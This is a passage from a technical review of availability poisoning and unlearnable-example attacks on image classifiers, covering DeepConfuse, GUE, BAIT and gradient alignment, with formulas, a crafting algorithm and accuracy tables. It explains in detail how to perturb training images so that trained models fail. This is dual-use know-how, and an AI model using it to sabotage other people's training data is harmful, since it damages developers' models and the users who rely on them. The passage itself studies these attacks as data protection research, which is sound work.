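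The auto-encoder attack, DeepConfuse, can be called white-box if the label refers to how the poisoner makes the perturbations, or black-box if it refers to the models they damage. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, uses the second sense. It calls a method white-box if the method needs the deployed model itself, grey-box if it shares a component with that model, such as a public pretrained network, and black-box if it works only with surrogates. The survey's table of unlearnable examples omits DeepConfuse, but by this definition it is a black-box method.

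Feng and colleagues showed the damage to other networks only in bar charts. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) later reproduced this transfer and reported exact figures in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*. They trained five common architectures on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by DeepConfuse, and clean test accuracy fell from 91–93% to between 20.56% (ResNet-50) and 29.02% (a wide residual network).

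The poisoner still has to guess how the victim will label the images. A scraper sorting photographs into "animal" and "vehicle" might label as "animal" both the photographs their owner labelled "dog" and those labelled "cat". In *One for All*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider it highly improbable that both parties use the same labels, and they count DeepConfuse among the methods that rely on matching labels.

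### A week of computing for a small dataset

Feng and colleagues do not report how long their attack took. Fowl and colleagues estimate 5 to 7 GPU-days for simple datasets, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for 24 hours. The attack simulates 500 training runs, so each run would take between 14 and 20 minutes. Fowl and colleagues mention the figure only in passing, while promoting their own attack, which needs less compute. The figure is plausible, though, because the pseudo-updates make each run much slower than ordinary training.

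The poisoner cannot do the 500 runs in parallel, because each run uses the generator that the previous run produced. Extra processors can only help by dividing the work within each step.

A week on one GPU is practical for a company that wants to protect one small dataset. Feng and colleagues also wrote that their scheme can scale to much larger datasets, but the computing time makes this doubtful. ImageNet has more than a million images, at least 20 times as many as CIFAR-10, so the attack would take at least 100 to 140 GPU-days if the time per image stayed the same. However, a 224 by 224 pixel image contains 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, and the work of a convolutional network of fixed design grows in proportion. That would bring the total to roughly 5,000 to 7,000 GPU-days, or 14 to 19 years on one GPU. Networks for large photographs usually shrink the image early on, which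 saves much of this time, but a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would also have to be larger than the five-layer one Feng and colleagues used.

More classes may also weaken the attack. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, Liu and colleagues found that DeepConfuse lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 70.59% to 25.73%, where guessing would give 1%. It was the weakest of the five attacks they compared on that dataset. Part of the reason may be that the generator does not see the labels, so it has to recognise the class from the image before it can add a consistent pattern. MTL-UE, a later attack that *MUGEN* (2026) describes, conditions its generator on the labels. Missing labels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Liu and colleagues' own generator doesn't see them either, and it lowered accuracy to 8.35%.

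A photo-sharing site receives its images one at a time, so it must gather a representative collection before it can train a generator. It cannot protect any uploads until the 500 runs are finished. If users later begin to post a new kind of picture, the site may have to repeat the whole process.

### How much the original experiments prove

Feng and colleagues used a weak classifier for CIFAR-10, but later tests have mostly settled that the attack also works on a stronger network. DeepConfuse lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 63 percentage points, to 31.10%, in the test by Fowl and colleagues, and by about 70 points, to 22.74%, in the test by Liu and colleagues. Both drops are larger than the 48.5 points that Feng and colleagues reported, so the weak classifier did not exaggerate the attack's effect. However, Yuan and Wu's weaker result shows how much the outcome varies between teams.

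The ImageNet experiment is much less informative. The mean accuracy of 54.2% has an uncertainty of about 3.5 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. However, the spread between runs suggests that some classifiers scored above 60%, so the attack may not have fully succeeded every time. The task was also easy for the generator, which had to produce only two distinguishable patterns, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the attack would perform on a dataset with a thousand classes. Yuan and Wu could not reproduce even this result.

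Feng and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible and print sample images, but they did not test this on human viewers. The claim is reasonable for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its own perturbations of that size on the same dataset as generally invisible. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have little detail to compare.

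Feng and colleagues used a budget of about 26/255 on ImageNet, more than six times the 4/255 that Fowl and colleagues describe as "almost imperceptible" on ImageNet photographs. Changes as large as 26/255 would probably show as grain or blotches in smooth areas such as sky or water, even if a jellyfish in the photograph were still recognizable.

On MNIST the perturbations are visible, but the digits stay legible, which may be enough for a data owner whose users only need to read them. A saboteur who wants to go unnoticed would need smaller changes. Rounding every pixel to black or white would remove the perturbation except in the grey edges of the pen strokes.

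The attack on MNIST is weaker when the perturbations are smaller. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a newer method on colour images. Small perturbations were invisible but protected the data less well, while larger ones were easier to see.

### One pass for each new image

DeepConfuse's main advantage is that it does most of its computation before poisoning the first image, since the trained generator needs only one pass for each new one. Attacks that craft images individually, as gradient alignment does, repeat an optimisation for each image. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisoning, for example, takes 250 steps of projected gradient descent per image. DeepConfuse's seven GPU-days of training average about 12 seconds per image over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and about 6 milliseconds over 100 million uploads.

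This advantage depends on whether the perturbations work on images the generator has not seen. Feng and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their experiments is encouraging. When they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier only the perturbations, it predicted the correct class for 78.57% of the training images and 72.98% of the test images. The perturbations for unseen images were therefore nearly as recognisable as those for the training images.

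Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a generator can perturb images it was not trained on. They trained generators on a random part of CIFAR-10, used them to perturb the entire training set, and then trained a victim on the result. When trained on 60% of the images, their own generator still lowered the victim's accuracy to about 20%, while DeepConfuse was much less effective with partial data. The unseen images came from the same dataset and the same ten classes, so the perturbations could be less effective on a site whose uploads change over the years.

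### Cheaper generators

Later researchers kept the generator and tried to avoid the 500 simulated runs. Liu and colleagues call DeepConfuse very time-consuming. Their alternative, the Game Unlearnable Example (GUE), uses a U-Net with the same tanh limit on its output, but it trains a single imaginary classifier alongside the generator and never resets it. For each batch, GUE takes a copy of the classifier and trains it for ten more steps on perturbed images. The fall in loss measures how much the classifier still had to learn from them:

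```
gap  =  loss on perturbed images now  −  loss on them after 10 more steps
```

GUE then changes the classifier's weights to make it worse on clean images, and changes both the classifier and the generator to shrink the gap. Shrinking the gap shapes the perturbations so that further training would leave the classifier at those weights. The calculation uses only first derivatives, whereas DeepConfuse has to differentiate through a training step.

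GUE also replaces the loss that the generator tries to raise. Cross-entropy on clean images has no upper limit, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments its gradients diverged, growing about a hundred times larger than those of the replacement loss. The replacement levels off once the classifier divides all its probability evenly among the wrong classes.

Training GUE takes 50 passes over the data with ten trial steps per batch, which amounts to roughly 500 passes of classifier training. That is about five of the 100-pass runs that Liu and colleagues use to train their victim models, while DeepConfuse needs 500 runs. The difference in hours is smaller, because GUE's imaginary classifier is a ResNet-18, which takes longer per step than a five-layer network. GUE was also the stronger attack, leaving the same five architectures with 12.97 to 14.68% accuracy.

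Liu and colleagues also describe ShortcutGen, a 2022 attack by van Vlijmen and colleagues that trains its generator against a network with fixed random weights instead of training a classifier. In their tests, it left a ResNet-18 at 24.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as DeepConfuse did, so DeepConfuse's long simulation seems to have made its attack little stronger on that network.

*CLPA* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) trains a GAN to make new images instead of perturbing existing ones. Zhao and Lao regard the natural images that even a good classifier gets wrong as a form of poison, and they generate more like them. The attack suits a saboteur who can add images to a dataset but cannot edit other people's. DeepConfuse had kept the correct labels three years earlier, although Zhao and Lao present CLPA as the first clean-label availability attack.

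### Generators for unknown datasets and tasks

A generator trained for one dataset is of limited use to someone who wants to protect images they upload later. Chen and colleagues therefore built 14A ("One for All"), a generator meant to work on any image without retraining. It replaces the imaginary classifier with CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and written descriptions in a shared space. The generator learns perturbations that move an image away from descriptions similar to it and towards an opposite one, so it needs neither the owner's labels nor the victim's.

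In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Cai and colleagues pursue the same aim by training a generator on artificially altered versions of the source images. They report chance-level accuracy on the original classes and on classes the generator was not trained on.

Other generators protect images against more than classification. In *UnSeg*, Sun et al. (2024) target segmentation, in which a model outlines the objects in a picture, and say their approach needs little computation. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang et al. (2025) train one generator against imaginary models for several vision tasks. At each step, they train on one task and test on another, so that the perturbations also work on tasks outside the training set. The generator in *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) lets one authorised network learn from the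 perturbed images but not others, which would suit an owner who wants to license data instead of withholding it.

Most of these methods, including DeepConfuse, assume that the victim starts with random weights. Many developers start with a pretrained network instead, and Li, Xu and colleagues show that this makes the perturbations much less effective. GUE reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to 23.17%, but that of a pretrained DenseNet-121 only to 72.31%. Their own attack, BAIT, uses an encoder-decoder generator and a pretrained imaginary classifier. It learns a pattern for each class that is strong enough to override the image, so the classifier should label a frog with the truck pattern as a truck. Like DeepConfuse, BAIT looks only one training step ahead. It reduced the accuracy of the four pretrained networks in the main CIFAR-10 test to between 14.40% and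 22.14%.

| Attack | Stand-in for the victim | Training before the first image | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ResNet-18 with random initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse (2019) | A new classifier for each run | 500 simulated runs, 5–7 GPU-days | 22.74% |
| GUE (2024) | One ResNet-18, never reset | 50 passes, ten trial steps per batch | 13.25% |
| 14A (2024) | None; uses CLIP | One generator, reused for new datasets | 41.34% |
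| BAIT (2026) | One pretrained ResNet-18 | 90 passes on one graphics processor | 10.18% |

The first two accuracies come from Liu and colleagues and the last two from Li, Xu and colleagues, so comparisons between the two teams' results are approximate. The high accuracy for 14A suggests that an attack is considerably weaker without the labels and the imaginary classifier.

BAIT also shows that a label such as "black-box" can mislead. Zhang and colleagues' survey classes BAIT as black-box, but in the main test Li, Xu and colleagues crafted and tested the perturbations on the same pretrained network, which is closer to the survey's definition of grey-box. In a separate test, they crafted the perturbations on a ResNet-18 and trained other pretrained architectures on the perturbed data. BAIT still outperformed the earlier attacks, though pretrained vision transformers resisted the perturbations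 better than convolutional networks did.

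## How do gradient alignment and reverse cross-entropy replace the simulated training run?

Gradient alignment replaces DeepConfuse's 500 simulated training runs with a single ordinary one. The poisoner trains a surrogate network on the clean images and freezes its weights. The poisoner then adjusts the pixels of the training images until a training step on them would make the surrogate worse at classifying the clean originals. This method checks only the direction of one step and relies on the victim's steps going the same way, without working out where the victim's training will end.

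### Misclassifying a single image

The method comes from targeted poisoning. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) wanted newly trained networks to misclassify one particular test image, such as a photograph of an otter that the network should label a Labrador retriever. An attacker who could add any image with any label could put the otter photograph in the training set as a "Labrador", and training on it would produce a gradient that moves the weights towards the mistake. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* cannot do this, but can slightly alter some photographs of real Labradors so that their gradient resembles the one the mislabelled otter would have produced. If the resemblance holds throughout training, every step that fits the altered Labradors also moves the network towards misclassifying the otter.

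Gradients vary too much in size during training to match exactly, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. They use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 91.25% of the time with cosine similarity and 61.25% with the ordinary distance between the two gradients. The distance worked better in very narrow networks.

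An earlier targeted attack, MetaPoison, unrolled two training steps in each of 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues calculate that this takes as much computation as about 8,900 passes over the training data for CIFAR-10, and would take more than 500 GPU-days for ImageNet. Their own attack took less than four GPU-hours on ImageNet, partly because it computes only on the poisoned images, often 0.1% of the dataset.

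Like other targeted attacks, it works poorly against several targets at once. With 16 target images and 4% of the training set poisoned, each target had only an 18% chance of being misclassified as intended.

### From one image to all of them

Four members of the *Witches' Brew* team worked on the paper on proprietary data, which appeared in March 2021. In it, Fowl and colleagues perturb every training image and replace the otter's gradient with one that stands for failure on the whole clean training set. In the notation used above, with all gradients taken at the surrogate's frozen weights θ:

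```
g_target    =  ∇θ Σᵢ L′( F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )           L′ = −log(1 − p)

g_craft(δ)  =  ∇θ Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ )       L  = −log p

A(δ)  =  1  −  ( g_target · g_craft(δ) ) / ( ‖g_target‖ · ‖g_craft(δ)‖ )
```

L′ is the reverse cross-entropy. It is close to zero when p, the probability the network gives the correct class, is close to zero, and large when p is close to one. The target gradient is the gradient of L′ on the clean images. The crafting gradient is the ordinary training gradient on the perturbed images with their correct labels, which the victim would compute if its weights equaled the surrogate's. The double bars denote the length of a gradient.

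The alignment loss A is one minus the cosine between the victim's training gradient and the target gradient. It is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 for opposite directions, and the poisoner chooses δ to make it small. When the two gradients point the same way, a training step lowers the reverse cross-entropy on clean images, so the network gives less probability to their correct classes. The same step also lowers the loss on the training images, so the victim sees nothing odd.

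The difficulty with 16 targets probably matters less for the attack by Fowl and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues found that their randomly drawn targets had little in common, so each one needed its own share of a small number of poisoned images. Fowl and colleagues can perturb the whole training set, and the clean images within a class are much alike.

### The crafting algorithm

Fowl and colleagues' procedure, with the settings for their standard experiments, is:

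```
 1  train a surrogate on the clean images, then freeze its weights θ
 2  compute g_target
 3  repeat 8 times:                                  (restarts)
 4      δ ← random perturbations within the budget
 5      repeat 240 times:
 6          augment the perturbed images at random
 7          compute the alignment loss A(δ)
 8          change δ to lower A, with a step of signed Adam
 9          move every entry of δ outside ±ε back to the limit
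10  return the δ with the lowest A
```

For CIFAR-10, the surrogate on line 1 is a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs, or passes over the data. For ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues saved time by downloading a publicly available trained network. A surrogate with random weights would take even less time, but in earlier targeted attacks, trained networks had given the most stable perturbations.

The target gradient depends only on the clean images and the frozen weights, so it stays constant while the perturbations change. The poisoner computes it once and can estimate it from a sample if the full dataset is too large.

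The eight restarts guard against a bad random starting point. The poisoner keeps the result with the lowest alignment loss on the surrogate, without training a victim on each candidate to see which does the most damage.

Line 6 prepares the perturbations for data augmentation. Most developers randomly shift, crop or mirror the images during training, which can spoil a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. In *Witches' Brew*, poisons crafted without augmentation succeeded every time against a victim that did not augment its images, but only 32.5% of the time against one that did. Crafting with augmentation raised the second figure to 91.25%. The poisoner differentiates through the shifts and crops to get derivatives with respect to the original pixels.

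The crafting gradient is a derivative with respect to the weights, and line 8 requires the poisoner to differentiate it again with respect to the pixels. Standard software can do this with a second backward pass through the network. The calculation uses a single set of weights, whereas unrolling has to track each pixel's effect through thousands of updates.

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that averages recent gradients. The signed version uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so pixels with small derivatives also change. Line 9 is the projection step of projected gradient descent. When Geiping and colleagues cut the number of steps from 250 to 50, the success rate of the targeted attack fell to 40%.

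The attack avoids simulated training but still takes a lot of computation when the poisoner perturbs every image. Eight restarts of 240 steps update each image 1,920 times, whereas training the surrogate takes 40 passes. Each update is also slower than an ordinary training step because it requires a second differentiation, so the total is equivalent to at least 48 training runs of the surrogate. But the restarts, unlike DeepConfuse's 500 runs, do not depend on each other, so eight processors can run them in parallel. Memory was also a constraint on ImageNet, so Fowl and colleagues crafted the perturbations in about 50 groups of 25,000 images and computed a new target gradient for each group.

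### Crafting images one at a time

The algorithm as written needs all the images at once, so it does not suit a site that receives uploads continuously. The crafting gradient is a sum over images, so its dot product with the target gradient has a separate term for each image. Only the length ‖g_craft(δ)‖ in the denominator links the images.

Fowl and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant when they differentiate. Each image's perturbation can then be computed from only the surrogate, the target gradient, and the image's own pixels and label. They prove that this gives a pixel the same perturbation as the full method if changing that pixel affects the dot product more than it affects the length. Such a loose condition is enough because the signed step uses only the sign of each derivative, so the neglected term can change a derivative's size without changing the perturbation,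 as long as the sign stays the same.

### Why the loss is reversed

A simpler target would be the gradient of the negated cross-entropy, log p. Lowering log p raises the cross-entropy, which is the poisoner's stated goal. Fowl and colleagues say only that reverse cross-entropy discourages the network from choosing the correct label. The negated version would do that too, but the two losses have different derivatives.

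A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z is the logit of the correct class, the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives

```
negated cross-entropy:     d( log p ) / dz          =  p(1 − p) / p        =  1 − p

reverse cross-entropy:     d( −log(1 − p) ) / dz    =  p(1 − p) / (1 − p)  =  p
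```

Both derivatives are positive, so lowering either loss lowers the correct logit. They differ in which images pull hardest:

| Surrogate's probability for the correct class | Pull of negated cross-entropy | Pull of reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A trained surrogate is confident about nearly all of its training images. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 49,500 images and 0.1 on the other 500. With negated cross-entropy, the confident images have a total weight of 495 in the target gradient and the hard ones 450. The hard images would therefore determine almost half of the target gradient, although they make up only 1% of the data and the surrogate already misclassifies them. With reverse cross-entropy, the totals are 49,005 and 50, so the target gradient depends almost entirely on the confident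 images, which the poisoner still has to spoil.

The same relation holds for the gradient with respect to all the weights. For any one image, the gradient of the reverse cross-entropy is p/(1 − p) times that of the negated cross-entropy, so it has the same direction but a different length. The choice of loss matters because the target gradient is a sum over images with different values of p. If p were the same for every image, the choice would change only the length of the target gradient, which the cosine ignores.

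The negated version has a further problem because training the surrogate lowers the cross-entropy until its gradient, and therefore the negated gradient, is close to zero. At an exact minimum, the negated gradient is zero and has no direction to align with. The reverse version gives a much larger weight to each image that the surrogate classifies confidently, so the per-image gradients do not generally cancel when summed.

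Fowl and colleagues took the loss from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, who used it for another purpose. They wanted to know whether a deep network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new images. To find such weights, they trained networks on a mixture of two losses:

```
(1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set   +   β × average of −log(1 − p) over a second set
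```

The second set contains other images from the same source, and β is their share of each batch. The first term rewards correct answers on the training set, and the second rewards wrong answers on the second set. On photographs of house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 100% accuracy on the training set and 28.2% on the test set. The same network with the same initial weights reached 97.1% after normal training.

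Huang and colleagues also searched around the path of ordinary training on a small artificial dataset and found bad solutions close to every point they checked, though training reached none of them. They attribute this to the shape of the loss, in which good solutions lie in wide basins and bad ones lie in narrow basins that training seldom enters. Their experiment changes the loss function, which a poisoner cannot do. Gradient alignment tries to have a similar effect using only the training images.

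The name "reverse cross-entropy" refers to different losses in different areas of research. In research on noisy labels, it usually means a loss that swaps the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula. Some work on detecting adversarial examples uses it for a loss that encourages a network to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes.

### A worked example with logistic regression

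An invented example that can be calculated by hand shows how tiny changes can reverse what a model learns. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total gives the predicted class, +1 or −1. Multiplying the total by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

Suppose every image has 10,001 features. One strong feature equals 1 when multiplied by the image's label, and each of the 10,000 weak features equals 0.02 when multiplied by the label. Training on these images makes the weights proportional to these values. If the weights equal the values, the score is 1 + 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 5, with 4 points coming from the weak features, and the model is 99.3% confident in the correct answer.

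With a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the poisoner can lower the strong feature to 0.97 and each weak feature to −0.01. The strong feature hardly changes, but all the weak ones now point to the wrong class. This perturbation also has the lowest alignment loss possible within the budget.

```
clean features × label:       c  =  (1, 0.02, ..., 0.02)            length 2.24
poisoned features × label:    u  =  (0.97, −0.01, ..., −0.01)       length 1.39

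c · u  =  0.97  −  10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01  =  −1.03
```

The gradient of the reverse cross-entropy on clean images is a positive multiple of c, because lowering that loss means moving the weights away from c. The ordinary training gradient is a negative multiple of the features the model trains on. Before poisoning, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. After poisoning, the cosine is 1.03 / (2.24 × 1.39), or about 0.33.

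A victim that starts with zero weights and trains on the poisoned images adds a positive multiple of u to its weights at every step, so they end up proportional to u. If they equal u, the poisoned images score 0.97² + 10,000 × 0.01² = 1.94 and the clean images score −1.03. Longer training scales up both scores by the same factor. The victim classifies all of its training images correctly and all clean images wrongly.

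A model that used only the strong feature would classify both poisoned and clean images correctly. If its one weight were 1, it would score 0.97 on poisoned images and 1 on clean ones. Gradient descent does not find that model because it uses every feature that helps to fit the data, including the 10,000 reversed weak ones. With fewer than 4,850 weak features, the strong one would outweigh them and the victim would still classify clean images correctly.

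In this example the surrogate's confidence is the same for every image, so negated cross-entropy would give the same target direction. The example therefore illustrates the alignment but doesn't show the advantage of reverse cross-entropy.

### What the attack has in common with DeepConfuse

DeepConfuse and gradient alignment look very different, but they push the training gradient in nearly the same direction. Neither paper makes this comparison, which is derived here from their formulas. With the pseudo-update, Feng and colleagues in effect train the generator to lower the dot product of the clean and poisoned gradients. A first-order expansion for a small step size α puts this in one line:

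```
L_clean( θ − α · g_poisoned )   ≈   L_clean(θ)  −  α · ( g_clean · g_poisoned )
```

Only the dot product depends on the perturbations. In the earlier one-weight example, the expansion predicts a clean loss of 0.02104 after the step, and the exact value is 0.02105.

For gradient alignment, the relation between the two losses gives

```
g_target   =   − Σᵢ  pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)  ×  ( clean cross-entropy gradient of image i )
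```

Aligning the poisoned gradient with this target points it against the clean gradients, giving more weight to images that the surrogate classifies confidently. Both attacks therefore search for perturbed images on which training undoes what a network would learn from clean ones. Geiping and colleagues mention other researchers' similar observation that earlier poisoning methods may already align gradients as a side effect.

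The remaining differences are practical, but they matter:

| | DeepConfuse | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at which the gradients are compared | Every step of 500 runs on perturbed images | One network trained on clean images |
| What the poisoner adjusts | The weights of a generator | Each pixel value of each image |
| Measure of opposition | Dot product | Cosine |
| Clean loss | Cross-entropy, to be raised | Reverse cross-entropy, to be lowered |

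The free perturbations can fit each image individually and use its label, which the generator never receives. Two similar-looking images with different labels can therefore get quite different patterns.

The dot product grows with the length of the poisoned gradient, so DeepConfuse's objective favors images that cause large training steps. The cosine does not depend on length. The reverse cross-entropy also cannot fall below zero, so it has a natural stopping point, which DeepConfuse's loss lacks.

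### One set of weights, many visited

The algorithm enforces alignment only at the surrogate's final weights. The victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other weight settings during training. Fowl and colleagues write that the gradients should ideally align at every setting, but the procedure doesn't check whether they do.

In a deep network, the direction of each gradient depends on the weights, so alignment for one set of weights does not guarantee alignment for another. The worked example doesn't show this problem because it uses logistic regression, where the training gradient is always a multiple of u and the target gradient a multiple of c. Their cosine is therefore 0.33 throughout training.

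The surrogate's weights are also an odd choice for measuring gradients, because the surrogate classifies clean images well and a successful attack keeps the victim from reaching such weights. DeepConfuse uses weights recorded while classifiers train on perturbed images, which are more like those of a poisoned victim during training.

Geiping and colleagues proved what would follow if the alignment did last. Let L_adv be the loss that the attacker wants to reduce and L_train the victim's training loss. Let K be a limit on how fast the gradient of L_adv can change as the weights move. An ordinary gradient step then reduces L_adv as long as

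```
step size × K   <   β · cosine · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L_train‖          for some fixed β < 1
```

(The last fraction is upside down in the printed proposition, but the proof has it as written here.) If L_adv also has a lower limit, and the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of L_adv shrinks to zero. The victim then settles at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, even though it was not trained on that loss. Reverse cross-entropy has a lower limit, but negated cross-entropy does not, because log p has no minimum.

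This theorem does not resolve the weak point, because it assumes that alignment lasts, which Geiping and colleagues call its strongest assumption. It also does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, because a stationary point need not have low loss.

They also measured the alignment while a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data. The average cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the victim's was positive in every epoch. In a network trained on clean data, it was positive at first and then turned negative. The positive values were small, as expected, because many batches contained at most one poisoned image. This is good evidence that alignment can persist after training changes the weights the attacker used to create it, but it comes from a targeted attack on one image.

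Geiping and colleagues offer a reason why the alignment might last as the weights change. With an unlimited budget, the best poison would be a copy of the target image with the wrong label, whose gradient would match the attacker's at all weights. A small perturbation can achieve part of this match. The equivalent for an availability attack would be to swap images between classes, so that those labelled "truck" show frogs. Such data would mislead a network at any stage of training. Perturbations that add some frog-like features to trucks should therefore remain partly effective as the weights change, unlike patterns that exploit peculiarities of the surrogate.

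Other targeted attacks suggest that much of the poison's effect is lost when the victim trains. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that made an attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch on images poisoned by gradient matching, only 8% of the poisoned images were needed, and the attack failed without them. When the victim trained only the last layer of a network known to the attacker, around 90% were needed. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of weights, because a small perturbation has trouble matching a gradient with millions of entries. Changes in the weights during training could produce the same pattern. The two scenarios also used different attacks, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

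One remedy is to craft the poisons on more than one set of weights. MetaPoison uses networks at several stages of training, but it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts against a ResNet-18, compared with 90% for gradient matching. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this gap doesn't show that sampling several stages is useless. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), a backdoor attack, also uses gradient alignment but retrains the surrogate during crafting, so the perturbations have to work at several sets of weights. Retraining and a better choice of which images to poison together raised the success rate by more than 250%. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, but it suggests that a single frozen surrogate is far from ideal.

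Fowl and colleagues do not report the cosine for their attack while a victim trains, so the evidence has to come from the victim's accuracy. In their main CIFAR-10 test, the attack lowered accuracy from 93% to 37%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.5%. Such a large drop would be hard to explain if the perturbations worked only at the surrogate's weights. But in their later comparison of attacks, DeepConfuse lowered accuracy more than gradient alignment did. This fits the suspicion that one set of weights is too few, although DeepConfuse's generator and different loss could also explain the result.

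## How much accuracy does gradient alignment remove when the victim's model is unknown?

When the poisoner knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training routine, gradient alignment lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 40 percentage points at the usual budget of 8/255. The victim still classifies about half of the clean test images correctly, compared with over 90% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Almost all of the evidence comes from Fowl and colleagues' paper on proprietary data, which introduced the attack. They perturbed every training image in each test.

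### ImageNet

The largest test used ImageNet. The surrogate was a ready-made ResNet-18, and the victim was a new ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs. The victim's accuracy was 65.70% after training on clean images, 37.58% with perturbations of 8/255, and 27.49% with 16/255. Fowl and colleagues describe the larger drop as more than 58%, which is the relative decrease; accuracy fell by 38 percentage points.

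Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so the victim still learned a great deal from the perturbed photographs. Forty epochs is a fairly short run, but the short training hardly affected the clean model's accuracy. In the later paper on adversarial examples, Fowl and colleagues trained the same architecture on clean data for 100 epochs and reached only 66.56%.

The ImageNet test was grey-box, because the surrogate and victim had the same architecture. The closest to a black-box test at this scale used the earlier targeted attack. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (Fowl, 2022) describes uploading a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for customers. Perturbations crafted on a ResNet-18 and added to 0.1% of the images made the service's model classify a chosen otter as a Labrador retriever.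 Gradient alignment can therefore work on a system whose training the poisoner cannot see, although this attack had one target image and a perturbation budget of 32/255.

### Known and unknown victims on CIFAR-10

Fowl and colleagues tested both settings on CIFAR-10. In the grey-box test, the victim was a ResNet-18, like the surrogate, and was trained with the team's own code. Poisoning reduced its accuracy from 93.16% to 36.83%. The standard error was 0.08 with clean training images and 1.94 with perturbed ones, so accuracy varies much more after training on perturbed images.

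The black-box test used training code from a popular public repository to train five common architectures for 50 epochs. All the perturbations were crafted on a ResNet-18.

| Victim | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 90.76% | 66.58% | 48.27% | 31.86% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 68.15% | 55.34% | 43.14% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.87% | 71.02% | 55.49% | 45.37% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.80% | 70.12% | 49.23% | 38.51% |
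| MobileNetV2 | 91.10% | 66.71% | 51.03% | 39.19% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the five networks lost between 38 and 45 percentage points of accuracy. Fowl and colleagues write that the attack nearly halves the accuracy of many of these models even at very small budgets. This is roughly right for 8/255, but at 4/255 the networks lost only about a quarter of their accuracy.

Larger perturbation budgets lower accuracy more, with diminishing returns. The first 4 brightness levels lower the networks' accuracy by 23 to 25 points, the next 4 by another 13 to 21, and the 8 after that by only 10 to 16. The results show no sign of the sudden threshold that Feng and colleagues found for DeepConfuse on MNIST. A data owner who wants less visible perturbations can therefore halve the budget and keep more than half of the effect.

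Knowing the victim's architecture seems to help the poisoner very little. ResNet-18, the surrogate's own architecture, lost the fewest points of the five at 8/255. Fowl's dissertation suggests that perturbations may carry over for the same reason as in research on adversarial examples, where an attack made for one network works on another to the extent that the two networks' gradients align.

The training routine appears to matter more than the architecture. At the same budget, a ResNet-18 reached 36.83% accuracy with the team's code and 55.34% with the outside code, a gap of 18.5 points, compared with 7 points across the five architectures. One known difference is that the team's code lowers the learning rate, the size of the training steps, in a few sudden drops, while the outside code lowers it smoothly. Fowl and colleagues did not test whether this causes the gap.

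### Six figures for one experiment

The paper gives several accuracies for what looks like the same experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255, and the team's later paper gives another.

| Accuracy | Where it appears | Victim's training code | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.83% | Comparison with TensorClog and random noise | The team's own | Standard |
| 44.82% | Baseline for the tests of defences and visibility | The team's own | Standard, as far as stated |
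| 46.66% | Baseline for the small-sample tests | Outside repository | Standard, as far as stated |
| 55.34% | Test of five architectures | Outside repository | Standard |
| 56.65% | The same test, repeated | Outside repository | Target gradient from 10% of the images |
| 53.67% | Later paper on adversarial examples | Adapted from the outside repository, 100 epochs | Not described |

The training code explains part of the spread, since both results with the team's own code are lower than all four with the outside code. The last two rows also differ from the fourth in known ways, and all three are within 3 points of each other.

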